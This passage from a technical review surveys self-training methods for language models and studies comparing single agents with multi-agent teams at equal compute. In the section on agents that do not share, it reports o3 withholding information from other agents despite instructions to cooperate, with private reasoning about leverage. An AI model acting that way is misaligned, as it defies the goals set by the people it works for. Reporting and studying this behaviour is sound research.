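Another view is that the starting model's strength matters more than clipping or contamination. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which the clipping bias was too small to explain the gains, and in which models outside the Qwen family also gained. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two tasks, although Llama almost never reasons in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random rewards help when the starting model can already produce useful behaviour in response to the prompt. In its test of training on strings of random tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

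The studies used different prompts, models and clipping, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open. It reports that the random-reward gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer exam that the model could not have memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, another newer test, and the gain came from the same few questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. A large gain on an old benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model learned from the correctness of its answers. A comparison with random rewards would show how much of the gain is possible without knowing the answers.

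### Majority vote as the reward

Random rewards reinforce whichever habits are already strong. A majority vote tends to favour right answers and needs no answer key. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct, and rewarded the answers that matched it. They trained the model with GRPO on the same questions they tested it on, going through AIME's 30 questions 80 times. Training on the test questions would normally be cheating, but here the model never had the answers. The table gives single-attempt scores before and after.

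| | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The model with the largest AIME gain in the table, from about four problems to twelve, had also improved with random rewards, so the vote may not explain all of its gain. But Llama gained 15 points on MATH, where random rewards had helped it little or made it worse, so the vote must provide some useful information. Scores on GPQA barely changed, just as voting had barely raised o1's.

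Zuo and colleagues stress that the trained model's single attempts became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which should have been the limit if the training only copied that vote. They could pass it because the model votes again as it improves. A question that the first vote got wrong can come out right later, once training on other questions has made the right method more common. This doesn't show that the model gained new abilities, since the right answer may well have been among the original 64 samples.

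When samples share an error, voting gives a wrong answer, and training on the vote also makes the model more likely to repeat that answer later. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted answers by how often they appeared in 64 samples. The very common answers were mostly right and the rare ones mostly wrong. The answers in between could be either, and they produced most of the misleading rewards. Several later methods therefore filter out questions on which the samples disagree, or give them less weight.

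Questions with several right answers cause a different problem, because a vote rewards only the most common one. *MS-TTRL* (2026) tries to keep the others. The method also takes a lot of computation, and *SelectTTRL* (2026) notes that about as much of it goes to questions the model already answers reliably as to those where training might help.

### A model as its own judge

A model can also judge whole solutions instead of voting on final answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied a training loop of this kind in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. Their main test was Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight, but then his statement would be true and Ann would be a knight too, which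 is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. A program can generate such puzzles with exactly one solution, and adding people makes them harder. The basic loop has four steps.

1. The model, acting as the generator, writes eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the verifier and judges each solution correct or incorrect 16 times.
3. If at least 60% of the judgements say that a solution is correct, the program labels it good. If at least 60% say that it is incorrect, the program labels it bad. It discards the rest.
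4. The researchers pair good solutions with bad ones to the same puzzle and train the model to prefer the good ones.

The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization. For a good solution y_w and a bad one y_l, it minimizes

L = −log σ( β [ log(p(y_w) / p_ref(y_w)) − log(p(y_l) / p_ref(y_l)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a solution, p_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before training, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At the start, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good solution and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

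The untrained Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, was a poor verifier. It judged only 55 of 100 solutions correctly when half of them were right. That is still enough to learn from. If the errors are independent, about 30% of the pairs have a right solution marked good and a wrong one marked bad, and about 20% have the reverse, so there are about three helpful pairs for every two harmful ones. The remaining pairs contain two right or two wrong solutions. After one round of training, the model judged 72 of 100 solutions correctly.

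Qi and colleagues compared this loop with more elaborate versions and with oracle supervision, in which the answer key replaced the verifier. In the revision version, the verifier also wrote feedback and the generator rewrote its solution, for up to four rounds. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. The model trained only on puzzles with two or three people, except in the rows marked "then harder", where a second round of training used puzzles with four or five.

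| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own judgement, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own judgement with revision | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Own judgement, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own judgement, then harder puzzles | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Answer key, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
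| Answer key, then harder puzzles | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Training on the model's own judgements improved results on every group of puzzles, including puzzles far larger than those it had trained on. Training on the answer key did better still, by about six points after one round and 8.5 after two. Qi and colleagues give the gap as 8 to 13 points, but the top of that range compares one round of self-judged training with two rounds that used the key. When the model trained on its own judgements of the small puzzles and then on the answer key for the larger ones, it also reached 53.3%. The key therefore helped most on the harder puzzles, where the model's own judgements were presumably least reliable.

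Model size made a large difference. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with revision, close to the 53.6% it reached with the answer key. On the largest puzzles, it scored 27.5% without the key and 27.0% with it. However, these comparisons use only one round of training on the key, and a second round raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by nearly seven more points. The 1-billion-parameter version started at 7.8% and didn't get past 8.4% using its own judgements. A puzzle with N people has 2^N possible answers, so random guessing would score about 7% across these puzzle sizes. The smallest model barely beat that, so it had almost no skill at the puzzles for its judgements to improve.

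To separate sharpening from expansion, Qi and colleagues compared pass@1 with pass@32. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. They conclude that the training mainly sharpens. However, pass@32 is less informative for these puzzles because 32 random guesses would solve about 60% of them, so lucky answers could hide a real expansion on the large puzzles. The MATH results are stronger evidence, since few of those answers are easy to guess. On MATH, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%.

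Outside logic puzzles, the gains were small. After training on 20,000 examples from a collection that included proofs and open-ended science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on MATH and 2.9 on word problems with tables, and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Doubling the number of examples added little and lowered two of the scores. Qi and colleagues suspect that the verifier couldn't distinguish sound arguments from plausible ones, though they could not rule out that the training questions were too unlike the tests.

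### An untrained model as a control

Whether a model seems to have gained or lost the ability to solve a problem depends on a small number of successes, which vary even when the model hasn't changed. Xu and colleagues measured this variation with a frozen control, a copy of the model that received no further training but went through the same evaluation as the trained versions. Any gain or loss in the control must be noise.

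One study tested Qwen3-8B, without further training, on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026, with 128 attempts at each. In the first run, the model failed every attempt at 25 of the problems. In a second run of the same evaluation, it solved seven of those 25. A common rule counts a model as having expanded to a problem if it goes from no successes to at least one. By that rule, the model had expanded to 28% of the problems it had missed, although it had learned nothing between the runs.

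A model can appear to expand its abilities by chance. If it solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, so it will appear to expand about one time in five. Each of the seven apparent expansions rested on a single correct answer, so requiring two seemed to rule out false expansions. But when Xu and colleagues compared eleven evaluations of the untrained model with one another, the stricter rule still gave a false expansion rate of 5.8%.

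They replaced the rule with a statistical test for each problem. The test combines the eleven evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 attempts and checks whether the trained model's success rate is higher than chance would explain. When they tested each of the eleven evaluations in turn as if it had come from a trained model, they got no false detections.

They then compared several kinds of training, using similar amounts of data and a stream of practice problems separate from the test. In one, as in STaR, the model trained on its own solutions that matched the answer key. In another, it trained on its own solutions that agreed with a majority vote. A third used the vote as a reward, as TTRL does. For comparison, the model also trained on solutions by gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger model, that matched the same answer key. The untrained model had solved 22 of the 60 problems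 at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training | Change in AIME score, in points | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Own solutions, majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Majority vote as reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| Stronger model's solutions (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

Using the answer key instead of the vote did not help the model improve on more of the rarely solved problems. The same key filtered the stronger model's solutions, so the difference came from the source of the solutions. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation, and with their explanation that a model can't learn much from solutions it hardly ever produces.

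Even distillation did not clearly produce expansion in the strict sense. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, training on the stronger model's solutions led to detected improvements on five across the three runs, compared with two for majority-vote training. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance, so the firm result is limited to problems that the model rarely solved.

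Self-training also made the model fail some problems it had previously solved. Xu and colleagues measured this on 1,163 MATH problems that the model solved about half the time. Of these, 106 went from solved to unsolved after the model trained on its own correct solutions, and 88 did after it trained on majority votes. The untrained control typically lost eight. More than half of the losses were larger than any change the control showed in 20 comparisons. Yet the average score of the run that lost 106 problems rose by 5.6 points, because the model gained more problems than it lost. Majority-vote training was less dependable, and in two of its three runs the model lost more problems than it gained. The researchers chose borderline problems to make changes easier to detect, so these results don't estimate how much a model would forget in ordinary use.

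In all three runs that used the vote as a reward, the model began to repeat itself endlessly on AIME problems. In one of them, the votes became more unanimous between the update that first damaged the model and the one that ruined it, and the share of correct votes rose from 78% to 85%. A developer who watched only the vote would have concluded that training was going well.

Xu and colleagues tested one model with 8 billion parameters, training it for three rounds of about 250 examples with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest alone. They write that their result shows only that such a short run does not expand a model's abilities. ProRL's claim about much longer training is therefore still untested by these methods.

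### Problems that the model sets itself

The methods described so far all need someone to supply the problems. In another group of methods, the model writes the problems too, which would remove one of the remaining limits on self-training, as long as something can still check the answers.

In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2025, a model proposes reasoning tasks in the form of code and then solves them, as Qi and colleagues describe it. For example, the model might have to work out the output of a short program from its code and input. A code executor, a program that runs other programs, confirms that each proposed task is valid and later checks the answer. No person writes the questions or answers, yet the feedback is as reliable as an answer key. The executor has much the same role as the rules of the game had for AlphaZero.

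Other methods of this type have no such outside check. R-Zero also starts without any human-made problems, but Qi and colleagues class it with TTRL as relying on the model's own feedback. The model can then make errors in both the questions and the answers. It may write a question that has no right answer, and a vote will still choose an answer.

| Method | Who or what supplies the problems | What decides which answers are right |
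|---|---|---|
| STaR and R1-Zero | People | Answer key or test cases |
| TTRL | People | Majority vote |
| Qi and colleagues' loop | A puzzle-generating program, or an existing collection | The same model's repeated judgements |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A program that runs code |
| R-Zero | The model | Feedback from the model itself |

Qi and colleagues tested Absolute Zero's released 7-billion-parameter model on their benchmarks. It scored 74.4% on MATH, close to the 73.5% of Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary fine-tuning. On the hardest MATH problems, it scored 32.8%, compared with 49.7% for the fine-tuned model. On Knights and Knaves it scored 5.1%, which is below random guessing, compared with 18.1%. The comparison is not a fair measure of the method, because Absolute Zero started from the base model, without the fine-tuning that the other model had received. The executor can confirm that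 a task is valid, but not that it resembles anything a user will ask. The results do suggest that practice on code puzzles cannot replace training on a wider range of problems, even when every answer has a perfect check.

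## Teams against single agents at equal compute (2025 to 2026)

Running several instances of a model can improve results without better training, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from teamwork. Anthropic's team of agents used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agent, so its lead may have come from the extra computation. Suppose that one agent has a 40% chance of solving each task, and that a team of four agents solves 60% of them. Four independent attempts by the single agent would solve 87% of the tasks at least once, so with a good checker it would easily beat the team. To show that teamwork helps, the team has to be compared with the best method anyone can find for using the same amount of compute on one agent.

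Experimenters also have to decide what to hold equal. If five agents debate for two rounds and each writes 1,000 tokens per round, they write 10,000 tokens in total, but each agent also has to read all five first answers before the second round, which adds 25,000 tokens of reading. A single agent that writes 10,000 tokens in one call reads only the question. The two systems are equal in written tokens, but not in total tokens, running time or price. A budget is also only a limit, and a model may stop long before reaching it. Between December 2025 and July 2026, three research groups published comparisons that controlled for compute in different ways, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

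### Five architectures on six benchmarks

The largest comparison came from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they revised in 2026, gave the same prompts and tools to five arrangements of agents:

- A single agent works in one loop and keeps the whole history in its context.
- In an independent team, several agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
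- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, all the agents exchange messages for several rounds and then settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers exchange some messages.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was no longer available for two of the six benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. The table shows average success rates for four of the architectures.

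| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
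| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | not given | 35.0% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 17.0% |

Kim and colleagues report these results as relative changes. The centralized team's rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis is a gain of 80.8%, and the independent team's fall from 56.8% to 17.0% on planning is a loss of 70.0%. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

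Judging by the agents' logs, the two extremes may differ because only one of the tasks had parts worth giving to separate agents. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two assignments were unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, and the messages used up tokens that the team could have used for planning. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed a merger's effect on operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and together they covered more sources than a single agent did by searching sequentially.

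### The 45% threshold and the error figures

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts a system's success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. From it they derived a rule that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule comes from two coefficients, +0.040 for team size and −0.236 for team size multiplied by P, the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. More agents therefore help only while 0.040 − 0.236 × P is positive, that is, while P is below 0.17, which they convert into a success rate of about 45%.

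Such a ceiling is plausible, because a team has little to add when one agent already succeeds most of the time, but the 45% figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be much lower or higher. The −0.236 also stops being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate on its own remains significant. However, that coefficient is positive and mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

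The benchmark averages fit the rule only loosely. Decentralized teams gained slightly on Workbench, where the single agent scored far above 45%, and most teams gained little or nothing on web browsing and command-line tasks, where the single agent scored well below 45%. The rule did better on individual models, correctly predicting the result for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, though each score came from only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 points.

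The regression explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among results held back from fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so measuring messages, overhead and duplicated work added almost nothing. The full equation also has the worst AIC of the four compared, although Kim and colleagues describe its AIC as the best (AIC penalizes extra parameters, and lower values are better). The full equation is more useful for ranking architectures. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for random choice, but it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had not been fitted to.

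Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, and they attribute the lower figure to the orchestrator's checks. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own. The independent teams' poor scores are weak evidence against majority voting, since their aggregator never compared the answers.

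The budgets were probably unequal too. Kim and colleagues report that every system had the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task on average. But centralized teams took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Success rates were nearly identical, at 46.3% for the centralized teams and 46.6% for single agents, yet single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The centralized teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes their losses on planning more convincing and their gains on financial analysis less so.

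### An argument from information theory

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, Stanford, April 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect single agents to outperform teams.

1. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that the agents in a team pass to one another. The agents write the messages from what is in C, so M depends on Y only through C.
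2. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A theorem called the data processing inequality holds that processing cannot add information about Y, so I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).
3. Someone who has C can always write the messages M for themselves and then follow whatever rule the recipient of the messages would follow. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

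Suppose the answer Y is one of four equally likely cities, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the full context C identifies the city, I(Y;C) is 2 bits. If an agent's summary M drops a detail and leaves two cities possible, I(Y;M) is only 1 bit, and even a perfect reader of the summary will be wrong half the time.

The theorem is sound, but it compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M and does not account for the computation needed to extract an answer. Suppose the task is to find the smaller prime factor of 8,633. The number determines the answer, so the message "try 89" adds no information, but it replaces a search with a single division (8,633 = 89 × 97). Similarly, a chain of thought adds no information about the answer beyond what the question already determines, yet models answer better when they write one. A language model has limited computation, so another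 agent's message can help it even when the message contains no new information.

The argument also assumes that the single agent has all of C. When subagents read pages that never enter the lead agent's context, as in Anthropic's research system, M contains information that a single agent would lack unless it read the same pages.

Tran and Kiela state that the inequality guarantees a single agent will do at least as well as a team only if the agent uses its context perfectly. They therefore predict that a team that filters the material may do better when a single agent makes poor use of a long or noisy context.

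### Single agents under equal thinking budgets

They tested this on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require linking several facts. A question might ask for the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. They used two open models and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. They capped the total thinking tokens for each system and divided a team's cap among its members. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in order, and an aggregator wrote the answer. In the ensemble, several instances answered separately and a judge chose one of their answers. The table gives average accuracy across the four models and two question sets.

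| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models had almost no room to reason. At 1,000, the single agent was clearly ahead, but by 10,000 debate and the ensemble had nearly caught up. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate led by 45.8% to 42.8%. Tran and Kiela count two systems as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. They write in their abstract that single agents "match or outperform" teams, which describes the data better than their title does.

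The systems had the same token cap but did not use equal amounts of computation, and the teams used more. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent wrote about 250 visible thinking tokens per question and the sequential team about 500. The single agent was still more accurate, which strengthens the case against the sequential design. However, the experiment did not show how well the single agent would have done if it had used its whole budget.

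A more serious limitation is that 10,000 tokens fit easily into one call. DeepSeek-R1 used almost that many on an average competition problem, and Anthropic's research system is meant for far larger jobs. The single agent's accuracy barely rose after 1,000 tokens, which suggests that these questions needed little reasoning once the model had the facts. A test this small nearly satisfies the assumption that a single agent uses its context perfectly, and it gives a team little opportunity to help.

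Tran and Kiela tested poor use of context by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with a mask symbol or random words, the sequential team did better than the single agent. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead at the heaviest damage. Users' documents are most likely to contain the last kind of damage, irrelevant but plausible text, so this result favours single agents more than the theory required.

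Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly both alone and as a sequential team, 124 only alone and 72 only as a team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question as the single agent. This helped it find answers that the single agent had missed, but the team also strayed from the question more often. A perfect judge choosing between the two answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. A team may therefore be useful partly as a second, different attempt, if something can recognise the better answer.

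### Voting, debate and mixture-of-agents at equal running time

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about teams in July 2026. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that had not been trained to write long chains of thought, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They estimated each method's running time from the number of calculations and the time needed to move the model's parameters in memory, and allowed up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer.

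| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | one answer | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

The mixture-of-agents used five copies of the same Llama model, so its lead over voting did not come from combining different models. Repeatedly revising a single answer did worse than keeping the first answer, as in earlier work on self-correction.

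Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over voting and mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead could each be due to chance. The researchers also picked the best setting for each method after seeing the scores. This gave debate and mixture-of-agents more chances of a lucky high score, because they have two settings to vary and voting has only one. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the overall pattern is clear, because mixture-of-agents was the most efficient method across many settings and on a second benchmark.

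With no more than about three times the compute of a single answer, voting was the best choice. Mixture-of-agents achieved most of its gain with about five times the compute. The extra compute raised accuracy by 2.2 points on questions the model usually answered correctly and by 9.0 points on those it usually got wrong. Choosing a larger model mattered more than any of these methods. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama never passed 53%, however many instances the researchers ran.

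### Why the results can all be right

A single agent can use extra compute only if it has been trained to do so. Llama 3.1 writes a short chain of thought and stops, so using 20 times the compute means calling it repeatedly, and the comparison is between ways of combining separate answers. Letting one instance read the others' answers may well help there. Gemini 2.5 and the open reasoning models that Tran and Kiela used can review their work and start over within one chain, which gives them much of what debate would add. Wunderlich and colleagues did not test reasoning models and name this as a question for later work.

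Whether a team helps also depends on the structure of the task. In PlanCraft, each move changes the starting position for the next, and in MuSiQue, each fact determines what the model must look up next. Dividing such work among agents adds a handover at every step, and information can be lost at each one. Financial analysis splits into largely independent parts. MMLU-Pro questions are hard to divide, but separate attempts at them can go wrong in different ways, so a later instance can combine the better parts of each.

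The third difference is size. None of the three studies compared a single reasoning model with a team on a task with many separate parts, with each side using the same total of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Anthropic designed its system for tasks of this kind and size, and the evidence on them still comes mainly from the company itself.

### The collaboration tax

A team can also fail because its members communicate badly. To measure this, researchers have to separate it from the difficulty of the task. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 kinds of puzzle that a model can usually solve when it has all the information. They then split the information between two instances so that neither half was enough. The tax for a model on a task is

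tax = (score of one instance with all the information) − (score of two instances with half each).

The tax is the drop in score from a single model to a pair of its copies. If the model scores 0.90 alone and the pair scores 0.60, the tax is 0.30, or a third of the solo score. A program graded every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged 50 runs of each task. The single model also got one chance to revise its answer, to make up for the pair's extra turns.

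The puzzles were spatial, relational or constraint-based. Some spatial puzzles require the instances to find a path through a grid, and one may count rows from the top while the other counts from the bottom. Relational puzzles involve connections among items that the two instances may describe in different words, and constraint puzzles require an assignment that satisfies a list of rules. For all eleven models, which came from seven providers, pairs lost the largest share of the solo score on spatial puzzles and the smallest on constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score and stronger models lost less, though even the best lost some.

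Sun and colleagues read descriptions of 700 failed conversations and identified four stages at which a pair goes wrong:

1. Grounding fails when an instance states something that neither half of the information supports, such as an invented value for a square on the grid.
2. Querying fails when neither instance asks the other for a specific fact that it lacks.
3. Integration fails when an instance commits to an answer before anyone has put the two halves together in one message.
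4. Re-derivation fails when the receiving instance accepts the proposed answer without working through it again.

A language model labelled the conversations, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of four human experts on the first three stages and less well on the fourth. To test whether these faults cause failure, the researchers added a short instruction for each stage to the prompt. The four instructions together recovered about 38% of the tax, with a margin of about 14 points either way. The researchers then removed one instruction at a time. Recovery fell to about 10% without the instruction to re-derive the answer, but was still 36% without the instruction to integrate, although missing integration had been the best single predictor of failure in the original conversations. The integration instruction may have added so little because an instance that reworks the whole answer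 has to combine the two halves anyway.

Mixed pairs did better than the average of their members. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35, and one of each scored 0.73. Sun and colleagues tested only three mixed pairs and no teams of more than two.

One instance could have solved the puzzles alone, so by design a team has nothing to gain. The tax therefore measures how much performance is lost by dividing information, and a real team may make up that loss by reading more or working in parallel. When the information has to be divided, for instance because two companies will not share their files, the tax estimates how much worse the result will be.

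### Agents that do not share

In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, both instances work towards one shared answer. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studies agents that have their own tasks and can help each other at no loss to themselves. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, and it keeps a copy of everything it sends. All agents have instructions to cooperate and to maximize the revenue of the whole system, but an agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits.

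The best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that follows these rules finishes 204 tasks. The table shows how close six of the eight models came to that number, first in normal play and then with one side of the exchange automated.

| Model | Normal play | Sending automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
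| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

o3 could ask for information and submit tasks competently, since it came close to the maximum when a program answered every request. But it reached only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 just had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information. Its private reasoning supports this, as about 39% of its thoughts explicitly discussed withholding or leverage. In one, it noted that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no trading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way.

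The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is less clear. In normal play it answered about 95% of the requests it received. Its score fell by two thirds only when the program began requesting every missing piece from every holder in every round, so it may have struggled with the number of messages.

Two small changes to the game helped some models a lot. Writing the best strategy into the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Paying an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent, a tenth of a task's value, almost tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely.

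Yadav and colleagues found no relationship between a model's general ability and its score in the game, but eight models are too few to rule one out. Their result seems to conflict with the finding that the collaboration tax shrinks as models improve. One possible reason is that each pair in Sun and colleagues' puzzles gets a single score, while the agents in the game can see one another's revenue and may treat the game as a contest. Better models may be better at communicating without being more willing to share. All eight models date from 2025, so the results don't show how later models would behave.

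### Teams of small models

Teams might also save money if several small models could replace a large one. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* Their team of agents had an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator and three sub-agents that searched the web, ran code and read files. The sub-agents reported only to the orchestrator, which worked from a short structured record of the results so far. All three systems in the table had the same tools, and the orchestrator or single agent wrote out its reasoning before acting.

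| | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 8 billion parameters | 21.8% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 13.0% |
| Team with an 8-billion orchestrator | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| One agent, 32 billion parameters | 23.0% | 60.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |

The small team roughly matched the large single agent. Its lead on AIME amounts to about six problems out of 60, which could easily be chance. The team used 43% fewer tokens than the single 8-billion-parameter agent, because a single agent rereads its whole history at every step while the orchestrator rereads only the short record. However, the single agents had no such record, so the lower token use and some of the accuracy may come from better record-keeping rather than from dividing the work. A single agent with the same record would have been a useful control.

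Żywot and colleagues found that a team's performance depended far more on its orchestrator than on its sub-agents. Letting only the orchestrator reason raised the team's GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0%, while letting only the sub-agents reason raised it to 15.8%. With a reasoning orchestrator, sub-agents with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as sub-agents with 32 billion.

Two of the earlier comparisons had the opposite result. In Kim and colleagues' mixed teams on web browsing, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. In Wunderlich and colleagues' study, a mixture-of-agents scored 69.6% with strong proposers and a weak aggregator, but 52.9% with weak proposers and a strong aggregator. The results probably differ because Żywot and colleagues' sub-agents ran searches and programs on instruction, while the workers and proposers in the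 other two studies had to reason about the problem themselves. A developer should therefore put the strongest model wherever the difficult reasoning happens.

### TRINITY, a trained coordinator

People designed the rules for all of these teams, but in *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) of Sakana AI trained a coordinator to assign the work. At each turn, the coordinator picks one of seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker carries out the next piece of the solution, and a verifier accepts the current answer or asks for changes. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

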